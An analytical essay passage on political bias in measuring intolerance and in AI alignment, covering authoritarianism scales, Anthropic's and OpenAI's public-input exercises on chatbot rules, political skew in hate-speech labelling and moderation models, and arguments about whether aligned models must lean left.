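Psychologists have had a similar argument about authoritarianism, roughly a willingness to obey strong leaders and punish people who are different. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno and his colleagues tried to explain the appeal of fascism, and called their questionnaire the F-scale (F for fascism). In 1981, Bob Altemeyer published a more reliable scale of right-wing authoritarianism. It combined submission to established authorities, aggression those authorities approve of, and attachment to convention.

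Many of Altemeyer's statements were about religion, sex and family life. For example, people scored higher if they disagreed that gay men and lesbians are as healthy and moral as anybody else. This view would raise a religious conservative's score even if he didn't want the state to punish anyone. Someone who wanted to jail bankers and close conservative newspapers might score low, because the scale had no statements about either. Altemeyer later wrote a scale for left-wing authoritarianism and found hardly anyone who scored high on it.

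In 2018, Lucian Conway and colleagues rewrote Altemeyer's right-wing statements so that the authorities and enemies in them suited the left. Liberals then tended to score higher than conservatives. Thomas Costello and colleagues went further in a 2022 paper, *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*. They developed a new 39-item scale with six samples totalling 7,258 people, and it had three parts:

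- aggression against people at the top of society, such as a wish to strip the rich of their belongings and status
- contempt for traditional values and the people who hold them
- support for censorship by those in authority, such as university bans on hateful speech

Costello and colleagues found that high scorers on the left and right shared many traits, but those on the left were less dogmatic and felt more negative emotion. They also found a strong link between left-wing authoritarianism and taking part in political violence.

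Critics, including the psychologist Artur Nilsson, doubt that the left-wing scales measure the same thing as the right-wing one. People who score high on Altemeyer's scale submit to established authority, whereas many who score high on Costello's want to overthrow it. A revolutionary may submit completely to his own movement's leaders, but his answers to statements about attacking the rich do not show whether he does. Some statements on the left-wing scales also resemble ordinary left-wing opinions, just as some of Altemeyer's resemble ordinary religious conservatism.

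Even if both scales measure authoritarianism, they can't show which side has more of it. People agree more readily with a ban on hateful speech at a university than with a leader who would destroy the nation's enemies, so a scale with more statements like the first produces higher scores. The scales are more useful for finding the most authoritarian people on each side than for comparing the sides.

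### Whether both sides dislike their opponents equally

For decades, psychologists found that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals, mostly by asking about groups such as black people, gay people and immigrants. Mark Brandt, Christine Reyna, John Chambers and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that people tend to see many of these groups as left-wing. When researchers also asked about groups such as businesspeople, soldiers and Christian fundamentalists, liberals expressed more dislike of them than conservatives did. On this view, both sides dislike people whose values conflict with their own.

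In an experiment published in 2015, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood tested how people would treat their political opponents. They asked Americans to choose between two school leavers for a scholarship, and in some cases revealed which party each student supported. About 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party. When the other party's student had better grades, about 30 per cent of Democrats chose that student, compared with about 15 per cent of Republicans.

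Vivienne Badaan and John Jost objected in 2020 to treating every negative attitude as the same kind of prejudice. A liberal who dislikes fundamentalists because they oppose gay marriage is reacting to beliefs that fundamentalists could change, while black people cannot change their race. Black Americans have also suffered far more from discrimination than businesspeople have. These are good reasons to worry more about some dislikes than others, but they don't excuse a liberal who assumes that a particular evangelical is a bigot without asking her.

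The evidence shows that both sides can be hostile to their opponents, but it gives no reason to assume they are equally hostile. In the 2021 experiment, conservatives were far more selective than liberals about ordinary political speech. Mutz found Democrats less tolerant than Republicans of the groups they most disliked. A researcher who expected symmetry could dismiss either result as a flaw in the method, and would then miss cases where one side really was worse.

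### The examples are part of the definition

Choosing which groups or statements a preference filter will use to identify intolerance is itself a classification. Suppose a designer discounts the preferences of everyone who would not let a controversial speaker appear at a university. Going by the Californian figures, if the example is the speaker who attacked mosques, the filter would exclude 69 per cent of liberals and 36 per cent of conservatives, counting people who were unsure. If the example is the speaker who attacked the Catholic Church, it would exclude 33 per cent of each. The same rule therefore has a political effect before anyone labels a preference, and the labellers' own politics can only add to that effect.

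Training the filter on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing examples would not make it neutral. Mutz's balanced list still led most people to judge a right-leaning group. If one side makes more demands to silence people, such a filter could be wrong about how common those demands are. The designer needs a reason for including each example that does not depend on which side it makes look bad. If attacks on mosques count because Muslims are a small minority, then attacks on other small religious minorities should count too, including conservative ones such as the Amish.

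## Two exercises in which AI companies sorted the public's preferences

Two AI companies have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, then decided which answers to use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its results in August 2025. Both companies removed or overrode some of what people wanted, though neither set out to identify illiberal preferences.

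### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic trained its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, a model compared possible answers and chose the one that best fitted a principle. Anthropic had written the list itself, and in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public could write it instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who said they had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this rule had attracted a lot of spam.

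Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers wrote the first 21 statements themselves, as examples for participants. They labelled eight of these as potentially controversial and tried to include a range of views, such as that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. They did not label "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" as controversial. Huang and colleagues doubt that their examples affected the result, because so many other statements followed. But they also report that, without examples, people in the pilots were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the examples did influence what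 people wrote.

Moderators then reduced the statements from 1,127 to 275. They removed statements that were "hateful or offensive", but also duplicates, nonsense, statements too badly phrased to understand, and irrelevant statements, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. Huang and colleagues don't say how many statements were removed for each reason, so the total doesn't show how hateful the public's suggestions were. Duplicates alone could account for much of the reduction if, for example, many people proposed that the AI should be honest.

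The moderators fixed their criteria in advance, basing them on existing guidelines for Polis, but the paper doesn't define "hateful". Suppose one participant wrote that the AI should tell users homosexuality is a sin, and another wrote that it should tell users religion is a delusion. A moderator could call both statements offensive, or treat both as opinions for other participants to vote on. A moderator who removed only the first would need a reason that didn't depend on agreeing with the second.

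Like bans on hate speech, a standard based on offensiveness may also exclude statements for their wording more than their aims. A participant who wanted the AI to refuse to help immigrants might avoid having his statement removed by asking the AI to "put citizens first".

In Goodin's terms, this was an input filter: it removed statements before the vote, so nobody learned how much support they would have had. At least one clearly political statement passed the filter, "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but it then failed because too few participants agreed with it.

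### How the consensus score works

Simply counting the votes would have let a large group overrule a small one. The researchers instead used a measure called group-aware consensus. The Polis software first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, putting people with similar votes together. In this case, it found two groups. For each statement, it then estimates the share of each group that would agree, and multiplies the shares:

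score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The score ranges from 0, if nobody in at least one group agrees with a statement, to 1, if everybody in both groups agrees. Across the 275 statements, the average score was 0.64 and the median was 0.70.

To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and found 95. They then added public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until these also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They matched the number of ideas because a list of similar length seemed the least likely to cause trouble in training. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, the list would have included some statements that were more divisive.

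| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.9025 | Included |
| 86% | 86% | 0.7396 | Included |
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Just excluded |
| 100% | 72% | 0.72 | Just excluded |
| 95% | 40% | 0.38 | Excluded |

The size of the groups doesn't affect the score. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, a statement that 95 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B agreed with would score only 0.38, even though almost 90 per cent of all participants supported it. A "pass" also lowers the score as much as a "disagree". If 80 per cent of each group agreed with a statement and the other 20 per cent passed, it would score 0.64 and fail, even though nobody disagreed with it.

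The cut-off also becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows, because the score multiplies the groups' shares together. With two equally favourable groups, a statement needs just over 85 per cent agreement in each, and with four it needs more than 92 per cent. So a designer who keeps the same cut-off but lets the software divide people into more groups will exclude more statements, without changing their view of which ones are acceptable.

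### Excluding divisive views without judging them

This score is not based on any of the five tests. It excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so nobody had to call either one illiberal. A participant whose statement failed learned only that one group did not support it enough, which is easier to accept than being told their view is hateful.

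But the score excludes divisive demands for equal treatment as readily as divisive demands for discrimination. If Americans had used it in 1960 to decide whether restaurants should serve black and white customers together, one opinion group could have kept that principle off the list. When the score excludes both sides' demands, the existing practice usually continues, which benefits the side that supports it.

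The score can also fail to protect a small minority. Huang and colleagues say that it helps to guard against the tyranny of the majority, and it does if the minority forms its own opinion group. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 participants belong to a despised minority, and the software has divided the participants into two groups of 500. All 10 are in group B, because they vote like its other members on most things. If everyone else agrees that the AI should refuse to serve the minority, the statement gets 100 per cent agreement in group A and 98 per cent in group B. Its score of 0.98 would be higher than that of any statement in the real exercise.

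A statement backed by Williams's prejudiced majority could therefore pass a consensus test, though the moderators would presumably have removed it before the vote. So the smallest minorities depended on moderation, the step that relied most on the researchers' judgement, and the formula could not have replaced it. The researchers also could not ensure that the sample was representative by race, because the survey company's tools did not let them use race to select it.

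### What the public agreed on

The researchers had 75 principles after merging similar statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares them with the 58 that the company had written and estimates that about half the concepts overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. It contains nothing about marginalised communities, historical injustices or democracy, although the researchers' examples had covered all three. Its closest principle to free speech favours going along with a conversation "without filter".

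Anthropic never applied to its own list the consensus test that it applied to the public's, and some of its principles, though they may be good ones, might have failed. One is to prefer answers with fewer "microaggressions", a term, rejected by many conservatives, for small slights against members of a group. Three concern what people with a non-Western background or culture might find offensive.

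The public's list also includes a principle favouring the response that "least promotes hate speech or harmful ideologies", and another against "extreme beliefs". People who agree on this wording can still disagree about almost everything it covers. A participant who considers socialism a harmful ideology and one who considers nationalism harmful can both vote for the first principle. A statement that named either ideology would probably have divided them and failed. The score therefore favours vague wording, which leaves the definition of "harmful" to the model during training.

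This is a reason to be less optimistic than the researchers, who found that people agreed on most statements and suggested that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. The agreement is real, but much of it was about statements such as "AI should be respectful". It doesn't show that people would agree on whether a particular answer about abortion was respectful.

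The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including race, religion and disability. The researchers also compared both models' answers to opinion survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. Both models matched liberals better than conservatives, and the public's constitution made no measurable difference to this. But the model with the public's constitution matched every political group less well, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

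Input from a representative sample did not make the model politically more representative. A process that excludes whatever divides the public gives a model little guidance on the questions that separate liberals from conservatives. The two models also had the same earlier training, which may be the source of the political lean. Whether training a model to be harmless itself pushes it to the left is a separate dispute.

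### OpenAI's comparison of a crowd with its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's existing rules for how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants saw between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make, each with four possible answers. They ranked the answers and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had selected requests on which people could reasonably differ.

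OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support different rankings, so another model might have produced a different figure. An average can also hide strong disagreement on some requests. If people agreed with the rankings 85 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the requests and 35 per cent of the time on the rest, the average would be 80 per cent.

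Researchers and AI models then looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to what participants wanted, concentrating on preferences that many participants shared. Staff reviewed the proposed changes, adopted some, postponed some, and set aside others "based on principle or feasibility". The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI changed its rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, the old rule allowed "general" persuasive content. The new one allows content about any politician, party or campaign if it is written for a broad audience and doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Because the rule depends on whom the text addresses and not on which side it helps, a socialist and a nationalist can both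 check whether it treats them alike.

### The two requests OpenAI declined

Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular people or groups, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI rejected tailored political content because it risked large-scale, individualised political targeting. OpenAI did not oppose erotica in principle, but said it needed more research and product work to offer it responsibly. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same two areas and reasons.

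This was closer to what Goodin called an output filter. OpenAI counted the preferences, found that they had support, and refused to act on them. Participants whose preferences were excluded didn't get what they wanted in either exercise, but outsiders could see what OpenAI had refused and roughly how popular it was. The moderators in Anthropic's exercise removed statements before anyone could learn how popular they were.

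OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content resembles the effects test. If a campaign sends each voter a different message in private, its opponents may never see what they need to answer, and voters can't compare what they were told. The argument does not require calling the participants intolerant, and it applies to campaigns on the left and right. But it depends on a forecast about how much such messages would influence people, and OpenAI says its data could not reveal this risk.

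Erotica raises the dispute over pornography between Dworkin and his feminist critics. OpenAI gave practical reasons for waiting, so it didn't have to settle that dispute.

Less than two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics, including the campaign group the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, by writing that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". He was right, but this was equally true in August, when OpenAI decided that adults should wait, and the participants' preference had not changed in between.

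OpenAI's best defence is that participants judged single answers without weighing the consequences of a general rule. Someone could prefer an erotic story to a refusal without having thought about children who use the service or adults who become emotionally dependent on it. That is a good reason not to turn the rankings directly into policy. But if the rankings are too unreflective to justify changing a rule, the 80 per cent figure can't show that the public endorses the rules that stayed the same.

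OpenAI had also said that it would be less willing to change the higher levels of the Model Spec, especially the "platform" level. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists limits on erotica and a ban on targeted political manipulation among the platform rules in the early 2025 version. So OpenAI had told participants that their views would count for less in two of the areas where they disagreed with it.

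According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec and the public can send feedback, but a group of staff from across the company has the final say. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", so reviewers may have reason to reject a popular proposal that would anger governments, even if it would harm nobody.

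The same document distinguishes hard rules from defaults, which users can change for themselves. Defaults reduce what some people lose by being in the minority. If most people want polite answers and one user wants to be insulted for fun, he can ask for that and usually get it. The participants who wanted tailored political messages could not get them, because the rule against such messages applied to everyone.

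### Criteria written by the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed version of the same exercise. It used criteria that participants had written for what a good answer should do or avoid. Participants had also rated such criteria from −10 to 10. Language models removed criteria that ignored the instructions, contradicted themselves, were unclear or too subjective to apply, or had little to do with the request. The published reasons for removal do not include hatefulness. About 15,000 criteria remained, for 986 requests.

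The researchers released this full collection, including its conflicts, and a "core" version. For each request, the core keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria. A language model helped merge and select them, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues say the core often reflects the biases of the dominant views among their participants.

The full version gives minorities much more influence than the core version, in which a criterion that only one person rated will probably disappear. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 8, its weight is 8 × 2 = 16. If one person writes a criterion that nobody else sees, and rates it 10, its weight is 10. One person can therefore have well over half the influence of 16 others, whether he wants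 more tolerance or less.

One of the requests came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion required the model to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions. Another required it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The selection process had treated these criteria as compatible. A parent whose religion teaches that same-sex relationships are less legitimate would say they conflict, because the second requires the model to take a side in her conversation with her child.

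Someone who thinks the equal worth of gay relationships is a settled question will see affirming it as no more partisan than affirming that the earth is round. But an atheist might ask for help explaining to a child why the family doesn't believe in God. If the criteria required the model to affirm that faith is as reasonable as unbelief, and called this neutral, the atheist would have the same complaint. In the published scoring, two OpenAI models passed the criterion on same-sex relationships, though one had mostly advised kindness and left a blank for the family's own belief, which hardly affirms anything about moral legitimacy. The results therefore depended on the scorer's judgement as well as the crowd's.

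In other examples, the crowd was neutral about one request and critical of another. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core criteria called for a tone "without praise or condemnation". When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, they called for the model to challenge his stereotypes. One reason for the difference doesn't depend on politics or culture, since the first user wanted information and the second wanted help denying people jobs. A fairer comparison with the manager would be a village elder in Senegal who asked how to keep women off a council.

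### Who decided, and who could object

Both companies published a good deal about their methods, which makes it possible to set out who made each decision.

| Step | Who classified | Stated rule | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: admitting participants | Researchers | Had recently read about and discussed generative AI | None described |
| Anthropic: moderation | Researchers | Remove duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible statements | A general feedback form |
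| Anthropic: selection | A formula applied to votes | Highest consensus scores, up to 95 ideas | None, but others can repeat the calculation |
| Anthropic: merging | Three researchers, by agreement | Combine statements that express the same idea | None described |
| OpenAI: finding disagreements | A model applying the Model Spec | Compare its rankings with participants' | None described |
| OpenAI: final review | Company staff | "Principle or feasibility" | General feedback on the Model Spec |
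| CoVal: cleaning | Language models | Remove unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or off-task criteria | None described |
| CoVal: core version | A language model, with human review | Keep up to four highly rated, compatible criteria | None, but the full version is public |

Outsiders could catch mistakes more easily under some of the rules in the table than under others. Anyone with the votes can check whether a statement scored 0.72 or 0.73, but can't check in the same way whether a statement was offensive or whether a proposal failed on principle. Publishing the data lets critics point out a bad decision but, unlike a right of appeal, doesn't oblige the company to correct it.

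OpenAI had earlier paid outside teams to try out ways of consulting the public. It reports that one team found a small group in every session who thought it wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. This group kept losing under majority voting. If they had formed an opinion group under Anthropic's method, they could have kept most restrictions off the list, and the majority who wanted restrictions would have had reason to complain. Choosing between these methods means deciding whether the minority or the majority should have to persuade the other.

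### What people ask for without a list

In both exercises, people reacted to statements or answers they were given. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead analysed answers to an open question from an earlier survey, which had asked 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 per cent of people mentioned it. Almost every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers.

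These low figures are compatible with the broad agreement that Anthropic found. Almost anyone will agree with a statement that an AI should be kind, but far fewer will think of kindness when writing a few sentences of their own. The figures show what was on people's minds, and are weak evidence that the other 51 per cent didn't care about truth.

The stronger finding is that people meant different things by truthfulness. Some of those who asked for it wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. On a disputed medical question, a model that deferred to experts would satisfy the second group but might seem censored to the third. In a consensus score, all of them would be counted as agreeing that "the AI should tell the truth".

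People also disagreed about guardrails, the limits that stop a model from giving certain answers. Some asked for them, while others rejected them as political correctness or censorship. Many distinguished between what the model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, a distinction that a simple ranking can't record. Someone who wants no crude jokes by default may be happy for others to request them. A company would be wrong to count that preference, which is a matter of taste, as a wish to ban such jokes.

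Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked how reliably people can classify such answers. Two people coded the same sample using the same list of values, noting whether each respondent wanted a value, rejected it or was unclear. Their agreement averaged 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a person and a language model on that sample was similar, at 0.55. Many of the values were less contentious than tolerance, and the coders had no stake in the result. In Anthropic's exercise, several researchers merged statements independently and then settled their differences. Huang and colleagues report no such check on the decisions about which statements were hateful.

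## Whether AI developers' definitions of harm favour one side

In Anthropic's exercise, a few moderators could read all 1,127 statements and decide which were hateful. A social media company has millions of posts to check, so it relies on software that applies somebody's definition of hate speech.

### How labels train a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. To build one, a company pays people to read thousands of posts and mark the hateful ones. Usually a few people read each post, and the company combines their answers into a single label. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the program's settings to bring its predictions for these posts closer to the labels. The program can then score unlabelled posts, usually from 0 to 1, and the company removes those above a threshold.

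The labels don't show who the labellers were. Suppose that 65 per cent of liberals and 35 per cent of conservatives would call a certain post hateful. If the company hires two liberals for every conservative, 55 per cent of its labellers will call the post hateful, and the majority label will be "hateful". If it hires two conservatives for every liberal, only 45 per cent will, and the label will be "not hateful". In both cases the program receives the label with no sign that the vote was close.

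Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether labellers differ in this way. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, a dialect common among black Americans, and the researchers considered the other five anti-black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". More conservative participants tended to rate the anti-black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one, so politics accounted statistically for about a fifth of the variation in those ratings.

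Although conservatives were more lenient about some things, they found the swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did. In another study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two black people rating each one. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A company that hired more conservatives might therefore remove more posts by black people, even if it removed fewer posts about them.

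These results show that labels depend on the labellers' politics, but they can't show which side labels more accurately. The researchers had decided which posts were anti-black before anyone rated them. One of these posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", which a conservative might defend as a complaint about policy. None of the 15 posts attacked white people, Christians or conservatives, so the first study could not test whether liberals overlook hostility towards those groups.

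Sap and colleagues also report that some earlier researchers had deliberately recruited liberal labellers. Classifiers don't necessarily follow liberal opinion, though. In a small test of Google's Perspective API, a widely used classifier, its scores for anti-black posts matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs slightly better than other people's ratings. The difference could have been due to chance.

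### Seven systems and the same sentences

Many companies now ask a general language model whether a post is hateful instead of training their own classifier. This requires fewer labelled examples, but the model's standard for hate speech comes from training that outsiders can't inspect. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including language models and specialised moderation services, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built the hostile ones by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, an insulting phrase and, in most cases, a call for action against the group. They used the same sentences for every group, so any difference in a system's scores between groups came from which group was named.

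The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. The table shows the average scores for identical attacks on Christians and on "woke people", a usually mocking term for people with progressive views on race and gender.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
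| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

All six gave higher scores to attacks on Christians, which we would not expect if they simply protected the left. But Christians are a religious group, and rules against hate speech usually protect religion more than political opinion. Across all seven systems, scores averaged 0.74 for attacks on religious groups and 0.56 for attacks on ideological groups. Comparing Christians with Muslims, or "woke people" with Trump supporters, would be a better test of political bias.

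Some of the disagreement is only about scales. OpenAI's service seems to flag sentences that score above 0.40, and Mistral's those that score above 0.63. The average attack on "woke people" would therefore count as hate speech under both, though it would only narrowly exceed OpenAI's threshold. Other disagreements are about what hate speech is. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to favourable sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Someone who wants to keep praise of white nationalists off a website would choose Mistral's service, and someone who objects only to attacks would choose OpenAI's. A website's owner may make this choice without realising it, for example by picking the cheaper service.

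Real posts contain jokes, quotations and coded language that these sentences lack, and companies have since replaced some of the models. But newer work also finds that models' judgements are unstable. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites several studies in which language models judged the same content very differently. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models that were told to judge posts as a person with left-wing or right-wing views would. Two of the larger models then flagged more hate speech against the side they had been assigned.

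Safety training may make a model harder to sway. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily restricted models with "uncensored" ones that had little safety training. The restricted models classified 69.0 per cent of posts correctly, against 64.1 per cent for the uncensored models, and their answers changed less when they played a political role. But "correctly" must mean matching somebody's labels. A model that consistently applies its own standard is more predictable, but that standard may still favour one side.

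### Hagendorff's case for a left-leaning model

Companies train chatbots to avoid many harms besides hate speech, and this training may affect a model's politics. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that it inevitably makes models lean left, and that nobody should call this a defect.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as they should, and Hagendorff starts from its usual goals of making them helpful, harmless and honest. Many studies have found that leading models lean left. He thinks many of them used poor methods, but that so many would not agree if the lean were not real. He attributes it to the later stages of training, when developers reward the behaviour they want. They treat hate speech, discrimination and exclusion as harmful, as the left does. They also reward answers that follow the evidence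 on climate change and vaccines, which the far right rejects more often. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model has to lean left, and that researchers who complain about the lean "are actively arguing against AI alignment".

He supports this with research on average differences between the two sides. Left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking, while right-leaning people score higher on a trait that involves cynicism and manipulation. Left-leaning governments tend to reduce inequality and spend less on the military, and in the United States liberal government is associated with longer lives.

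But the average character of a view's supporters is very weak evidence of whether the view is right. Surveys have often found that conservatives report being happier than liberals, and few liberals would accept this as an argument for cutting taxes. The findings about governments are more relevant because they concern results, but they are mostly correlations. American states with liberal governments also tend to be richer, which could explain part of the difference in health. Hagendorff's choice of results matters too. He treats low military spending as a way of avoiding harm, but a Ukrainian who expected a Russian invasion would have considered it dangerous.

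Hagendorff also uses "liberal" and "left-leaning" as if they meant the same thing. In the broader sense, a liberal supports basic liberties and equal standing, as many conservatives do. A model that refuses to write racist abuse is liberal in this sense. It would be left-wing if it also favoured higher taxes or stronger trade unions, but harmlessness requires neither. Hagendorff includes free speech among the conservative values that developers neglect, along with authority, loyalty and purity. But free speech is one of the oldest liberal causes, so a model that neglects it may be left-leaning by his account without being very liberal.

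The argument depends most on which harms count. When two people consider whether courts should release more suspects before trial, one may think of an innocent man who loses his job while in jail, and the other of a suspect who attacks a woman after his release. Both want to prevent harm. If developers train a model to give more weight to the lost job than to the attack, they have made a political choice, even if they thought they were only making the model safer.

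A religious conservative could use Hagendorff's reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He could define harm to include abortion, divorce and blasphemy, point out that the left tolerates all three, and conclude that a harmless model must lean right and that anyone who objects is against alignment. Hagendorff would presumably answer that the conservative has the wrong list of harms. Hagendorff may be right, but he would then have to defend his own list rather than just say that models should be harmless.

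His point about honesty is stronger. A model should not describe vaccines as dangerous to seem balanced. But honesty helps the left only on questions where the left has the facts right. Green parties in Europe have campaigned against genetically modified food, which most scientists consider safe to eat, and an honest model would have to disagree with them. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which training models to be more truthful moved them to the left, but the result may depend on which truths the researchers chose. Many political questions also remain after everyone accepts the facts. Evidence that people are warming the planet does not settle whether to build nuclear power stations or tax carbon.

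Hagendorff's best point is that no definition of harm is neutral. Developers can't avoid choosing one by training a model to treat nothing as harmful, because it would then help anyone who wanted to hurt people. But if every definition involves a choice, developers could have chosen differently, and models' left-wing lean is not inevitable. Hagendorff concedes that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and says that current practice doesn't consider these values. Someone who asks developers to consider them still wants models to be aligned, but in a different way.

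### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) try to rely less on contested values. They oppose training AI to follow aggregated preferences, because many popular preferences are bad. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be brought up properly. A model that reflected local opinion would endorse physical punishment wherever most people held that view.

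One proposal sets a minimum standard for every model, whatever its users want. The model should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and developers should measure this by results rather than by whether the user is pleased. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the model may pursue this aim. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't help without breaking one of these limits, it should refuse.

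Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt on matters above the floor. A model should follow local customs, except in units of measurement. Where values conflict, as with economic growth and conservation, it should present the range of reasonable views. A value belongs in this range if no external benchmark shows one side is right and a model can serve either side without going below the floor.

Much of the argument about religious symbols, speech and immigration would be above the floor. A model could help a teacher in Quebec argue against the ban on religious symbols, and help a secular parent argue for it. It could write a speech in favour of the Swiss population cap, but not invent crime figures for it. It could make Daniel Féret's case for sending immigrants home, but not blame immigrants in general for the attacks of 11 September. This approach distinguishes arguing for a policy from making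 false claims, and it would rule out a made-up statistic about evangelical Christians just as it would one about Muslims.

However, the floor may not exclude everything that Kazeev and Phan want it to. They say an AI should not endorse caste segregation or reproduce a population's misogyny, but also that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. By their own rule, such values belong above the floor unless they conflict with competence, accuracy, honesty or lawfulness. The Santa Clara Pueblo's membership rule was written down and predictable, and the council could apply it honestly. Excluding it requires the principle that women and men have equal standing. Kazeev and Phan could reply that lawfulness requires uniform rules, but a voting age also treats people differently. Someone still has to decide which differences are arbitrary, which is what the two sides at Santa Clara disagreed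 about.

Lawfulness is also difficult to apply to disputes about courts. Kazeev and Phan use it mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, and they don't want AI to erode this. An opponent of Mexico's judicial elections would say that the reform erodes it, because judges now need political support. President Sheinbaum would say that nepotism among the old judges had already eroded it. Kazeev and Phan think institutional benchmarks can measure a legal system's predictability, but these benchmarks often rely on expert ratings, and political scientists disagree about whether those ratings have become too negative.

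Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as predictability, "not blind obedience to every statute". If lawfulness meant obeying every statute, it would depend on each country's politics. They cite a United Nations report that 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. A model that enforced local statutes might refuse a gay couple advice in one of these countries and give it to them in Spain. But Kazeev and Phan don't explain how a model should recognise an unjust law, except when the law makes the model say something false. A Syrian man who asks how to join his wife in Switzerland without a permit wants to evade the law. Whether a model should treat him like a tax cheat depends on whether the law is unjust to him, which is a political question.

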